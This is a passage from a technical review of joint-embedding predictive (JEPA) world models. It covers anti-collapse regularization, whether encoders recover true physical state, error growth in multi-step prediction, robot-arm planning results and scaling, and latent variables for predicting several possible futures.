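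To compute the penalty, the method picks a random direction and records how far along it each representation in the batch lies. A batch of 256 images gives 256 numbers. A statistical test measures how far their distribution is from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the method repeats this for many directions. If the encoder had collapsed, all 256 numbers would be identical and the penalty would be large. Checking one direction at a time is enough in principle, because a distribution that is Gaussian along every direction is Gaussian overall.

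LeCun advocated information-maximizing methods in 2022, and SIGReg is closer to them than the slow target encoder, which is a form of distillation. However, most of the results on natural video come from the V-JEPA models. *LeVJEPA* (August 2026) aims to pretrain on video "without the heuristics", the phrase in LeJEPA's title.

### A frozen encoder or a joint one

Someone building a planner can freeze an existing encoder and train only the predictor, or train both together. Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2 before training its robot version on less than 62 hours of robot video. A frozen encoder keeps what it learned from internet video, but actions and robot states can't shape its representation, as Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*

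LeWorldModel, a 2026 system that LeCun co-authored, trains a small encoder together with an action-conditioned predictor, using SIGReg to prevent collapse. Learning to predict the effects of actions therefore shapes the representation directly. But the encoder is not pretrained on a million hours of other video, so what it retains depends on the robot or simulator recordings and on the loss.

### When the representation matches the world

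Avoiding collapse only guarantees that different images get different representations. Klindt and colleagues studied when the encoder also recovers the true state. Suppose the state *z* is a list of N numbers, such as the two joint angles of a robot arm, and a camera turns it into an image. The encoder turns the image into a representation *h*(*z*). At best, *h*(*z*) = Q*z*, where Q is a rotation or a reflection. For two angles, a rotation by 45 degrees gives their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. This preserves the distances between states, and a linear formula recovers the angles.

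Their theorem guarantees this result for LeJEPA under the following conditions:

- The N numbers in the state are independent, and each changes independently of the others.
- The distribution of states is the same for both views.
- Each number in the state follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
- Between one view and the next, the state changes by *z*′ = ρ*z* + √(1 − ρ²)η, where η is fresh random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, says how similar the views are.
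- The representation also has N numbers, SIGReg has made it exactly Gaussian, and training has found the lowest possible loss.

The proof uses the fact that nonlinear functions of the state lose correlation between views faster than linear ones. With ρ = 0.9, a linear function of the state has a correlation of 0.9 between two views, a purely quadratic one 0.9² = 0.81, and a cubic one 0.9³ = 0.729. LeJEPA's first term rewards high correlation, so it favors a linear encoder over any nonlinear one. A converse theorem shows that, among worlds with independent, stationary states and additive noise, only Gaussian ones give this guarantee. Another theorem shows that planning in the representation yields the same actions as planning in the true state if the planning objective depends only on quantities that a rotation leaves unchanged, such as distance to the origin.

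#### The robot-arm test

Klindt and colleagues tested this on Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist joint. The encoder reduced each 64 by 64 pixel image to two numbers. In one condition, the joint angles were drawn at random in a way that satisfied the theorem's assumptions, and a linear fit between the representation and the true angles reached an R² of 0.95, where 1 means perfect recovery. With ρ at only 0.3, R² was 0.67.

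In the other condition, the angles came from 10,000 episodes of a policy already trained to reach targets. The angles now explained at most half of the variation in the representation (R² of 0.50). Predicting the angles from the representation worked somewhat better, with an R² of about 0.8 for each joint when the two frames were 8 steps apart. With adjacent frames, the wrist angle could not be predicted (R² around zero).

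The trained policy kept the wrist near two positions, so the distribution of its angles was far from a bell curve. The joints also moved at different rates, and the shoulder often turned past a half circle, where the angle wraps around. All three violate the theorem's conditions at once, so the test can't show how much each one matters. Klindt and colleagues conclude that training data should come from something like an even random walk. That is hard to reconcile with learning by observation, because most video of people shows them pursuing goals. If the Reacher result carries over, passive video would be less favourable training data than a random walk.

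Even in this small test, about 36% of runs with SIGReg collapsed without batch normalization, a standard rescaling step. The theorem also leaves out actions. Adding a learned predictor hardly changed recovery in a small experiment, but Klindt and colleagues have not proved that it never will. They tested planning without a controller moving an arm, by drawing straight lines between start and goal in the representation and looking up the nearest stored images. The resulting paths were about as direct as lines through the true joint angles when the encoder was trained on random poses, but took detours when it was policy-trained.

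### A representation that omits the robot

A more damaging case comes from *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), in which Zhu, Penachio and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on a toy world with two balls. A white ball bounces around by itself, and a red one moves only when the agent pushes it. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one. Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of images to measure how strongly the distance between their representations correlated with the distance between a ball's positions. The correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red ball, which the agent controls.

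They call this *physical representation laziness*. The encoder had not collapsed, since its representations varied widely from image to image. But the prediction loss and SIGReg require only predictable variety, and the white ball's movement seems to have been enough to supply it. Four-step planning with this representation succeeded 1.1% of the time.

To fix this, Zhu and colleagues add an auxiliary head, a small network that must recover the balls' positions from the representation during training and is then discarded. Success rose to 92.4%, though the white ball's position became somewhat harder to recover from the representation. On four standard tasks, where plain LeWorldModel already succeeded 66% to 91% of the time, the head added only 2 to 5 percentage points. All the tests were in simulation, and the simulator supplied the exact positions.

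Yan and colleagues found a similar omission in a simulated task where a robot arm handles a cube. They trained probes to read the robot's own state from LeWorldModel's representation. The gripper's position was easy to read, but its yaw (rotation about the vertical axis) was nearly absent, with a correlation of at most 0.11 between the probe's estimates and the true values. The correlation was about 0.5 for DINOv2, a frozen image encoder trained on far more data. Their version of LeWorldModel, PSG-JEPA, is also trained to predict the robot's joint angles, gripper state and pose, and how the joint angles change between frames. This extra training, called *physical-state grounding*, raised the yaw correlation to 0.98. The labels come from the robot's own sensors, so they take almost no extra work to collect.

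A weak probe result doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a larger network might be able to extract it. Planning can also succeed despite a weak result. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, LeWorldModel reached its goal 85% of the time on Reacher even though distances in its representation were almost uncorrelated with distances between the true states. The two-ball case is stronger evidence that missing information can harm planning, because the planner failed almost completely and recovered once the missing quantity was restored.

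### Levels of abstraction and priming

LeCun's perception module has two features that these encoders mostly lack. The first is a state at several levels of abstraction, which his stacked JEPAs would supply. In Meta AI's example, the state would include both "a cook is making crêpes" and the path of the cook's hand. V-JEPA 2.1 applies its loss at several depths to improve its final representation, but this doesn't give a planner a separate, coarser state that it can predict further ahead. Researchers have built such levels on top of encoders, mainly in systems that plan at several time scales.

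LeCun also wanted the configurator to prime perception for each task, since only a small part of what a camera sees matters at a time. People do this when they look for one item in a cluttered drawer. He suggested changing the weights of the encoder's early layers to spot simple patterns, and feeding extra inputs to its later layers to judge relations between objects, such as whether two parts fit together.

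V-JEPA 2's encoder takes only video as input, so it represents a clip the same way whether the robot is about to pick up the cup or wipe the table. The task comes in afterwards, through a probe or a planner. TD-MPC2's task code comes closer to making perception depend on the task, but a person supplies the code and the agent has already trained on those tasks. The auxiliary heads from Zhu's and Yan's groups also influence what the encoder keeps, but only during training, so a robot that later needed some other property of the scene would have to retrain its encoder.

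## World model: predicting what an action will do

A state representation describes the current scene. To plan, an agent also has to predict how its actions would change the scene. In LeCun's proposal, the world model both fills in what perception missed about the present and predicts what comes next. Nearly all the work on JEPA world models since 2022 is on prediction, and most of it uses robot arms, where an action is a small movement of the hand.

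### From a camera image to a predicted state

V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot version of V-JEPA 2, shows the whole chain. Assran and colleagues trained it on DROID, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. They cut the recordings into four-second clips of 16 frames. For each frame *x*[k], training goes through four steps:

1. The frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder turns the frame into a state representation *s*[k] = Enc(*x*[k]). This is a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers in each, or about 360,000 numbers.
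2. The recording supplies the hand's pose *p*[k] as seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. The action is the change in pose, *a*[k] = *p*[k+1] − *p*[k].
3. The predictor, a network of about 300 million parameters, takes the representations, poses and actions up to moment k and outputs an estimate *ŝ*[k+1] of the next representation.
4. The encoder processes the real next frame, and training reduces the difference between the two.

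If the fingers hold a cup and the action moves the hand 10 centimetres to the left, the predictor should output what the encoder would produce for a frame with hand and cup 10 centimetres further left. The one-step loss averages the error over the clip's 15 transitions:

*L*(one-step) = (1/15) Σₖ ‖*ŝ*[k+1] − Enc(*x*[k+1])‖₁.

The encoder is frozen, so its representations cannot collapse during this training. The loss also requires no reward or task label. The 62 hours of video included failed attempts, and Assran and colleagues ignored the records of which task the operator was attempting.

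For planning, a person supplies an image of the desired end state. The cost of an action sequence is the distance between the representation of that image and the representation predicted at the end of the sequence.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

In the one-step loss, every prediction starts from the encoding of a real frame. A planner has a real frame only for the first step, so each later prediction starts from an earlier one, including its error.

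Let δ be the largest error that the predictor makes from a true state, and let Λ be the largest factor by which it can stretch an error already present in its input. The error *e* after *H* steps then has the bound

*e*[H] ≤ Λ*e*[H−1] + δ = δ(1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λᴴ⁻¹).

The bound grows in proportion to the horizon if Λ is exactly 1, and exponentially if Λ is larger. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* that neural networks generally have a Λ of at least 1.

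As a hypothetical example, if a predictor places the cup within 1 millimetre of the truth at each step and Λ = 1.2, the error bound is 7.4 millimetres after 5 steps and 26 millimetres after 10. Model-predictive control limits this error because each new plan starts from a fresh image, but it does not help with tasks that need a long plan from the start.

The usual remedy is a rollout loss, which trains the predictor on its own output. Starting from one real representation, the predictor runs forward *K* steps, and the loss compares the result with the encoding of the frame that really came then:

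*L*(rollout) = ‖Pred(*s*[1], *a*[1], …, *a*[K]) − Enc(*x*[K+1])‖₁.

V-JEPA 2-AC adds this loss with *K* = 2 to the one-step loss. A longer rollout trains the predictor to correct its own errors, which lowers Λ, but it makes each single step a little less accurate, which raises δ. In the cup example, suppose δ rises to 1.3 millimetres while Λ falls to 1.1. The bound is then slightly larger than before after 5 steps, at 7.9 millimetres, but smaller after 10 steps, at 21 millimetres.

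Terver and colleagues trained predictors with rollouts of up to six steps and found that the best length depended on the data. Two steps worked best in simulated environments, and six worked best on DROID.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on a real arm

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, without any further training. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model, which is a network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings and then on all of DROID, and it received goal images too. The success rates are averages over the two laboratories, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory:

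| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

For pick-and-place, Assran and colleagues also supplied two intermediate goal images, because working from only a final image would have required longer plans than the model could make reliably.

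The V-JEPA 2 paper also tests LeCun's case against predicting video by comparing its model with Cosmos, a video-generation model trained on 20 million hours of video and then fine-tuned on DROID to take actions as input. In the one laboratory where both ran, Cosmos reached target positions 80% of the time but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded 60% of the time on the cup and 50% to 80% on pick-and-place. The comparison was somewhat uneven because Cosmos is so slow that its planner could try only a tenth as many action sequences, though that slowness is part of LeCun's argument.

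The predictor was imprecise about distance. For a move of about 10 centimetres, the lowest-cost action was about 5 centimetres in the right direction. Frequent replanning can make up for this underestimate, but an error in direction is harder to correct. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from the image which way the robot's axes point, often with the robot's base out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked for all their experiments.

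### Three smaller models in simulation

DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWorldModel also learn from recorded images and actions, with no reward, and plan towards a goal image. They differ mainly in where the encoder comes from.

DINO-WM (2024) freezes the image encoder DINOv2 and trains a predictor of about 20 million parameters on its grid of local features. PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model, 2025) trains encoder and predictor together. To prevent collapse, it uses a loss with seven terms derived from VICReg, and this makes training unstable and hard to tune. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, reduce the loss to two terms:

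‖Pred(*s*[t], *a*[t]) − *s*[t+1]‖² + λ × SIGReg, with λ = 0.1.

The second term is the same anti-collapse penalty as in LeJEPA. Only one weight, λ, needs tuning, compared with six in PLDM. The encoder has about 5 million parameters and the predictor about 10 million, and both train together on one GPU in a few hours. LeWorldModel represents each frame with about 200 times fewer feature vectors than DINO-WM, which makes planning up to 48 times faster.

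Published scores for these systems are hard to compare. According to *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), the PLDM and DINO-WM groups each wrote their own version of the same navigation test, Two-Room, and the two versions differ by well over a hundred edits. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, therefore ran the main methods in one code base with identical planning settings. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose. In OGBench-Cube, a simulated arm moves a cube. The success rates were:

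| Method | Push-T | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | 78% | 62% |
| Imitation policy with no world model | 75% | 84% |
| TD-MPC2 | 12% | 4% |

LeWorldModel matches a much larger pretrained encoder on Push-T but falls behind on the cube, which is visually richer. The imitation policy, which learned to copy the recorded actions for a given goal, beat two of the three world models on the cube. Copying works well when an expert made the recordings. World models may have the advantage when the recordings are poorer, since PLDM generalized better in 2D navigation than the policies it was compared with, especially when the training data were far from optimal.

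TD-MPC2 did badly because it could not interact with the environment. Maes and colleagues suspect that its planner chose actions unlike any in the recordings, for which the predictor's output was wrong. They checked their implementation by letting it learn online on the tasks from the original TD-MPC2 paper. Hafner and colleagues had guarded against the same problem in Dreamer 4 by keeping the policy close to human behaviour.

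### Which design choices mattered

Terver and colleagues started from DINO-WM, varied one component at a time and measured how well the result planned. Their environments were simulated mazes, Push-T, simulated arm tasks from a suite called Metaworld, recordings of real Franka arms, and Robocasa, a simulated kitchen. The best settings were different for simulated navigation and real-robot data:

| Choice | Simulated navigation | Real-robot data |
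|---|---|---|
| Encoder | DINOv2, small | DINOv3, large |
| Predictor depth | 6 layers | 12 layers |
| Rollout steps in training | 2 | 6 |
| Frames of context | 3 | 5 |
| Planner | Cross-entropy method | Cross-entropy method |

**Encoder.** The DINO image encoders clearly beat V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 at the same size. Terver and colleagues attribute this to DINO's sharper object boundaries. If a cup occupies its own few cells of the grid, moving it changes only those cells, which is easy to learn. V-JEPA spreads the cup over more cells. The result is some evidence against the claim that training on video is the best preparation for acting, but they did not test V-JEPA 2.1, which improved local detail. They also gave the video encoders two copies of each still frame, so they did not test how well those encoders represent motion.

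Giving the model two frames of context instead of one brought a large gain, because a single frame can't show velocity. Three frames are enough to infer acceleration. Very long contexts made results worse, partly because short recordings can then no longer be used for training. At 14 frames, only 86% of the DROID videos were long enough.

Giving the model readings from the robot's joints or hand consistently helped. Without them, the Metaworld arm got near its goal and then oscillated, because the last small movements hardly changed the image representation.

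Larger encoders and deeper predictors did not improve results in simulation but steadily improved them on the real recordings. The simulated tasks may be too simple to need larger models, and a bigger representation can make it harder for a planner to tell nearby states apart.

The comparison covered two gradient-based planners and two sampling planners. The cross-entropy method, which samples action sequences and refines them, performed best overall. V-JEPA 2-AC also uses it, and TD-MPC's planner works in much the same way. Gradient-based planning, which LeCun hoped differentiable modules would allow, did best on Metaworld, where moving straight towards the goal usually works. It failed in the mazes, where going round a wall means first moving away from the goal, and it did much worse on the real recordings. The other sampling planner, from the Nevergrad library, matched the cross-entropy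 method on real-robot data and needed no tuning. With every planner, squared distance worked better as a cost function than the sum of absolute differences.

Together, the best choices raised success over DINO-WM by 2 to 15 percentage points, for example from 64% to 79% on a navigation task with a wall. On the simulated arm and kitchen tasks, the reported uncertainties ranged from 7 to 17 points, so some of those gains may be noise. Terver and colleagues also retrained V-JEPA 2-AC after fixing a bug in its rollout loss. It did slightly better than their own model at placing objects in the simulated kitchen, 33% against 31%. On the real recordings, they measured only how close the planned actions came to the recorded ones, and their own model did better.

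### A predictor with eight billion parameters

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) tests how far the gains from size on real-robot data continue. Terver and colleagues' largest predictor had about 229 million parameters and trained on 8,000 recordings. *RoboJEPA* trained predictors from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, all on top of a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. With the older V-JEPA 2 encoder, results had not improved predictably with size. The training data combined 23 public collections from 12 kinds of robot, with 15,022 hours of video, 6,692 of them with matching actions.

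They measured prediction error over nine steps in scenes absent from training and fitted it to

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(α − γ ln *C*),

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training and *E* is the error that more computation would not remove. With γ = 0 this is the ordinary power law known from language models. They fitted the curve on models of up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the 4- and 8-billion models. On DROID it missed by 0.0006, and the ordinary power law missed by 0.002. But *E* came out at about 0.2 on DROID, and the largest models were already close to it. With the existing data and training method, then, a still larger predictor would gain little.

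In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in a consistent order as training computation rose. Reaching a position took about 10²⁰ operations, and moving while holding an object took about 3 × 10²⁰. Getting around an obstacle started at about 10²¹, and pushing an object towards a target at about 10²². At first, larger models weren't reliably better at the obstacle task, and a 300-million-parameter model often beat a billion-parameter one. The predictors had trained on two-step rollouts, so for the last phase of training Zholus and colleagues switched to ten-step rollouts and higher-resolution images. Larger models then did reliably better, and the estimated floor *E* fell. Since they changed both at once, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

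On a real Franka arm, the models had to plan from a single picture of the final state. The table sets them beside two vision-language-action models that take written instructions:

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | 5% | 0% | 53% |

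Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the goals and training differ. π₀.₅ never lifted an object, which may be because DROID consists mostly of pick-and-place and rarely includes instructions to "lift". The RoboJEPA models' performance declines more gradually as tasks get longer. Their 27% on pick-and-place is lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's 65% to 80%, but V-JEPA 2-AC had intermediate goal images.

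### Small changes that break the models

All these scores leave open whether a predictor has learned how things move or only how they move in scenes that look like its training data. Maes and colleagues' benchmark, *stable-worldmodel*, published in May 2026, tests this by changing one property of Push-T at a time. Success rates fell as follows:

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
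| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Agent's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Agent's size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block's size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Agent's shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block's shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

With the scene unchanged, the models scored far below the 94%, 78% and 92% of the standard comparison, so the drops in this test should be measured from 50.8% and 20%. Even from these lower baselines, recolouring the background eliminated almost nine tenths of LeWorldModel's and PLDM's successes. Recolouring the agent or the block barely changed DINO-WM's score, but that score was already low. Adding more than a few coloured squares to the scene also lowered every model's score.

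Sensitivity to background colour is a surprising fault in a JEPA, whose encoder is supposed to drop irrelevant detail. A likely reason is that the background never changed colour in training. The loss therefore didn't train the encoder to ignore the colour, and a new colour could shift the whole representation.

Tech Times, which reported on the benchmark, suggested a link to Klindt and colleagues' theorem. By this explanation, expert recordings cluster around a few goals, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the encoder recovers the true state. That could explain part of the weakness, but evenly spread agent positions would not by themselves show the encoder a new background colour. The explanation also can't account for DINO-WM's results, because DINO-WM does not train its encoder on these recordings.

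#### Does a lower prediction error mean better planning?

Maes and colleagues ran 256 plans under each of four conditions, which ranged from familiar expert recordings to random movements with every visual property changed. The prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. Zholus and colleagues, by contrast, found that prediction error tracks planning success closely enough to be used in place of robot trials.

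Both can be right, because they measured different things. Zholus and colleagues compared whole models and found that those with lower average error planned better. Maes and colleagues looked at single attempts by one model, where the error was a poor guide to whether the attempt would succeed. A small error in the predicted gap between finger and rim can ruin a grasp, while a large error in the far corner of the table may be harmless. Average error is therefore useful for choosing between models trained in the same way, but it is a poor way to tell whether a robot's next action will fail. The early obstacle results from RoboJEPA suggest a further limit, since larger models trained with two-step training had lower average error but did not make better long plans.

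### Filling in the unseen, and one model for everything

The predictors do the second job LeCun gave the world model, and in the form he asked for. They predict in representation space, run together with perception, a cost and a planner, and have controlled real robot arms. However, they output only one future for each action, while he wanted several when the outcome is uncertain.

Current systems do much less to estimate what the robot cannot see. V-JEPA 2 learns by completing hidden parts of a video, but for V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues replaced its predictor with one that only runs forward in time. The predictor can still infer velocity from a short memory of recent frames. That memory could also help with objects that pass out of view, though Terver and colleagues note that this rarely happens in DROID and Robocasa. RoboJEPA attends to at most eight earlier steps, so a cup that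 went into a cupboard a minute ago is no longer in its context. Zholus and colleagues fine-tuned a version on three camera views, and it did carry details seen by the side cameras into its predictions for the wrist camera. They show this in sample videos but give no score for it. V-JEPA 2-AC's trouble when the robot's base is out of view is clearly a failure to estimate what the camera doesn't show.

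LeCun also hoped for one world model that would serve every task. Because a goal image defines the task, one trained predictor can already reach, grasp and push without retraining. Progress in covering many environments has been slower. The three smaller models are trained from scratch for each simulated environment, and V-JEPA 2-AC covers one type of arm at a table. RoboJEPA is the broadest, with a single network for 12 kinds of robot, but it translates each robot's actions through input layers specific to that robot, so a new kind of robot would need new layers and some data to train them. Its planning tests cover only two platforms, and all its training data show robots handling objects. A model that also covered walking, driving and people's behaviour would come closer to what LeCun had in mind, and *RoboJEPA*'s scaling curve suggests that getting there will take more varied recordings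 rather than more parameters.

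## Latent variables: predicting several possible futures

The JEPA planners that have run on real robot arms predict one next state for each action. This works when an arm pushes a block and the block simply moves. It fails when the same state and action can lead to different results. Suppose a ball balances on a ridge and will roll one unit left (−1) or one unit right (+1), each half the time, and nothing in the camera image shows which. A predictor trained on squared error has to output a single position *m*, and its average error is

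½(*m* + 1)² + ½(*m* − 1)² = *m*² + 1.

The lowest value is at *m* = 0, the top of the ridge, where the ball never ends up. If the ball rolled right 80% of the time, the lowest value would be at *m* = 0.6, where the ball also never ends up.

*Branch-JEPA* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that a different loss changes which summary of the futures the predictor gives, but the predictor still gives only one. V-JEPA 2-AC trains on absolute differences, for which the best single prediction is the median. If a ball goes to +1 80% of the time, the median is +1, which is a real outcome, but the prediction leaves out the other future, which happens 20% of the time.

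A latent variable *z* that can be 0 or 1 lets the predictor give both answers, with Pred(*s*, 0) = −1 and Pred(*s*, 1) = +1. During training the recording shows what the ball did, so the procedure tries each value of *z*, keeps the one with the lower error and adjusts the predictor for that value. LeCun gives the example of a car at a fork in the road, where *z* stands for the branch it takes.

### Limiting what the variable carries

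If *z* is unlimited, the predictor can collapse by copying it. The error would then be zero even for a ball at 7, far off the table.

LeCun's four remedies prevent this in different ways. If *z* has only *K* possible values, at most *K* predictions can be exactly right, and with two values the ball at 7 has an error of (7 − 1)² = 36. A short *z* confines the error-free predictions to a surface with few dimensions. Noise blurs *z*, so that it can't specify an exact answer. To keep *z* sparse, training adds a penalty to the prediction error:

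R(*z*) = α Σ |*z*ᵢ|.

Suppose the predictor outputs its own forecast plus *z*, with α = 0.5. If the ball stops 1 unit from the forecast, the lowest possible sum of error and penalty is 0.44. If it stops 7 units away, the lowest sum is 3.44. Training therefore favours a predictor that forecasts as accurately as it can from the state alone and uses *z* only for the remaining difference.

Drozdov, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2024) included a latent variable *z* in a video JEPA in *Video Representation Learning with Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*. They prevented collapse with terms taken from VICReg and used gradient descent to find the value of *z* that best explained the frames that followed. This search requires the future frames, so it works on a recording but not for a robot that has yet to act. Their goal was better video representations, and they did not use the model for control.

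### Choosing actions under many futures

For planning, LeCun proposed to draw *z* at random, using the regularizer as the source of the probabilities:

p(*z*) ∝ exp(−R(*z*)).

Values of *z* that had a low penalty in training come up often in planning. If the ball rolls right (*z* = 1) 80% of the time, a suitable regularizer has R(1) = −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and R(0) = −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The penalties can be fixed, or a network can compute them from the current state, or the configurator can set them. The agent draws a *z* for every step of a plan, predicts the resulting states and adds up their costs, then repeats with new draws. It looks for the actions with the lowest average cost, or the lowest combination of average and variance.

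If *z* has *k* possible values at each step, a plan of *t* steps has *k*ᵗ possible futures. With four values and 10 steps, each action sequence has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 futures. A planner that compared 512 sequences, as TD-MPC does, would have to score about 537 million futures. LeCun proposed searching selectively and pruning, as Monte Carlo tree search does.

How an agent combines these futures can change its choice. Suppose the arm has to carry the cup past the ball, which rolls into its path 10% of the time. The cost function assigns going straight a 0 if the ball stays clear and a 50 if it hits the arm. It always assigns going round a 6.

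| What the planner scores | Straight | Round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at the ball's average position | 0 | 6 | Straight |
| Average cost | 5 | 6 | Straight |
| Average cost + 0.01 × variance | 7.25 | 6 | Round |
| Worst case | 50 | 6 | Round |

The first row is what a predictor trained on squared error would give, since the ball's average position is well outside the path. The predictor would still give a cost of 0 if the ball rolled into the path 20% of the time, although the true average cost would then be 10. LeCun reserved the worst case for situations with opponents, such as games, where the agent should look for the values of *z* that raise its cost.

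### What the robot planners do

The main JEPA planners don't use latent variables to predict several possible futures. They usually predict one outcome for each candidate action sequence and compare it with the goal, as *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) summarizes. *VJEPA* described the existing JEPA planners as "uniformly" deterministic in January 2026, and the later LeWorldModel and RoboJEPA also predict a single outcome.

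These planners succeed partly because their tests contain little uncertainty of this kind. On a table where only the arm moves things, the result of an action is mostly predictable. LeCun expected that an agent's model of its own body might need no latent variables. Model-predictive control also helps, because the next camera image shows which way the ball went, but that image comes too late if the first move has already put the arm in the ball's path. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence that predicting one future is enough in busier places.

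### Probabilistic JEPAs

*VJEPA* replaces the single prediction with a probability distribution over the next representation. Training raises the probability assigned to the representation that actually followed, while a regularizing term limits how far the distributions can stray from a reference. The paper gives an algorithm for planning with samples from this distribution, and an extension that multiplies it by a second distribution encoding a goal or a physical constraint. The evidence is limited to one experiment on a small linear system with a noisy distraction. The VJEPA models learned to ignore the distraction, while models trained to reconstruct their input did not. An August 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues describes variational JEPA as verified only in theory and toy experiments.

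A single bell curve, the simplest distribution, doesn't solve the ball problem. If the ball ends at −1 or +1 equally often, the fitted curve has mean 0 and variance 1, so its density is about 1.6 times as high at the top of the ridge as at either real outcome.

#### A fixed set of futures

Branch-JEPA outputs *K* separate representations, each with a probability π. This is close to LeCun's discrete latent variable, with the branch number as *z*. One way to train it updates only the branch nearest to what happened. The other scores the whole set:

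Σₖ πₖ D(*x*ₖ, *y*) − ½ Σₖ Σₗ πₖ πₗ D(*x*ₖ, *x*ₗ),

where *y* is the real outcome and *x*ₖ the prediction of branch *k*. The first sum penalizes distance from the truth, and the second gives credit for spread. If the ball ends at +1, a single prediction of 0 scores 1. Two branches at −1 and +1, with probability ½ each, score 1 − ½ = 0.5, which is better.

Each branch covers a whole stretch of time, so the number of futures doesn't multiply at every step. Song and colleagues tested this on Argoverse 2, a collection of recorded traffic scenes, where the model sees 5 seconds of traffic and predicts a road user's next 6 seconds in 60 steps. Six branches give six futures, whereas a new six-way choice at every step would allow 6⁶⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁶.

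Song and colleagues tested the model on 24,988 scenes that they had kept out of training and tuning. Scoring the whole set of branches during training gave results 5.8% to 6.5% better than other ways of training the same six branches. On average, 5.36 of the six branches were distinct. In an OGBench maze task with teleporters, an audit of the predicted transitions found verified routes in 19.2% of cases, against 3.9% for a mixture density network (a network that outputs several bell curves). These are all tests of prediction. Song and colleagues suggest that planners could use the set of branches, but they do not use such a planner to control a car or robot.

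#### Planning with the full distribution

The clearest demonstration that predicting several futures can improve a plan is *MDN-VJEPA*, an October paper by Huang (2026), who also wrote *VJEPA*. The predictor outputs several bell curves, each with its own probability. The model chooses one bell curve for the whole route, because choosing again at each step could produce a route that goes left, then right, then left again.

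In the test, a simulated point robot has to get past an obstacle in 12 steps. For the same starting state and action, chance decides whether it passes above or below, and some actions are safe on one side only. Huang trained one model and planned with it in two ways, first scoring the average predicted route and then averaging the cost over the full distribution. Other planners in the test used a single bell curve or a weighted set of exact routes in the style of Branch-JEPA. The results are averages over five training runs:

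| Planner | Success | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Several bell curves, average route only | 44.4% | 1.20 |
| Several bell curves, full distribution | 99.75% | 1.16 |
| Single bell curve, full distribution | 100% | 1.45 |
| Weighted set of exact routes | 94.0% | 1.16 |

The average route often cleared the obstacle even when one of the real routes ran into it. With the single bell curve, the planner avoided collisions by taking a detour about 25% longer, because the curve put probability in the gap between the two routes. The first two rows use the same trained model, so the difference between them comes entirely from how the planner used the predictions.

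The set-up was favourable because Huang worked directly with the simulator's states, without training an encoder, and the simulator produced exactly the kind of two-way split that the model can represent. In a separate experiment, a single bell curve did as well as the mixture when the two outcomes nearly overlapped. The result shows why a planner should keep separate futures, but not that a JEPA can learn them from video.

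#### Random prediction in a working agent

*JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a complete agent. Its predictor is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce the next state. Different noise can give a different future, so the noise serves as *z*. In use, the agent draws *z* at random, so it can't choose a *z* that copies the answer, even though *z* has 1,024 numbers, as many as the state. In training, the network does receive the real next state, blurred by a random amount of noise, which resembles LeCun's noisy option.

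The encoder learns from this prediction task and from predicting rewards and when the game will end, without reconstructing images. The policy then trains in imagined futures, as Dreamer's does with its own random state. The agent therefore learns actions that do well on average over many futures, but it does no lookahead when it plays.

JEDI was competitive with strong agents on 26 Atari games, with five training runs per game. Lim and colleagues reported the better of two batch sizes for each game, which slightly inflates the scores. Those games are deterministic, so they are a poor test of how JEDI handles uncertainty. In an ablation on five games, replacing the diffusion objective with squared error made the agent worse, which suggests that some of the benefit does not come from predicting multiple futures. The more relevant test was on three games where each action lasted a random 2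 to 6 frames, and JEDI consistently beat Dreamer 3 on them. Three games are a small sample, but JEDI combines a JEPA-style model that makes random predictions with an actor and a critic in one agent.

#### Uncertainty about the present

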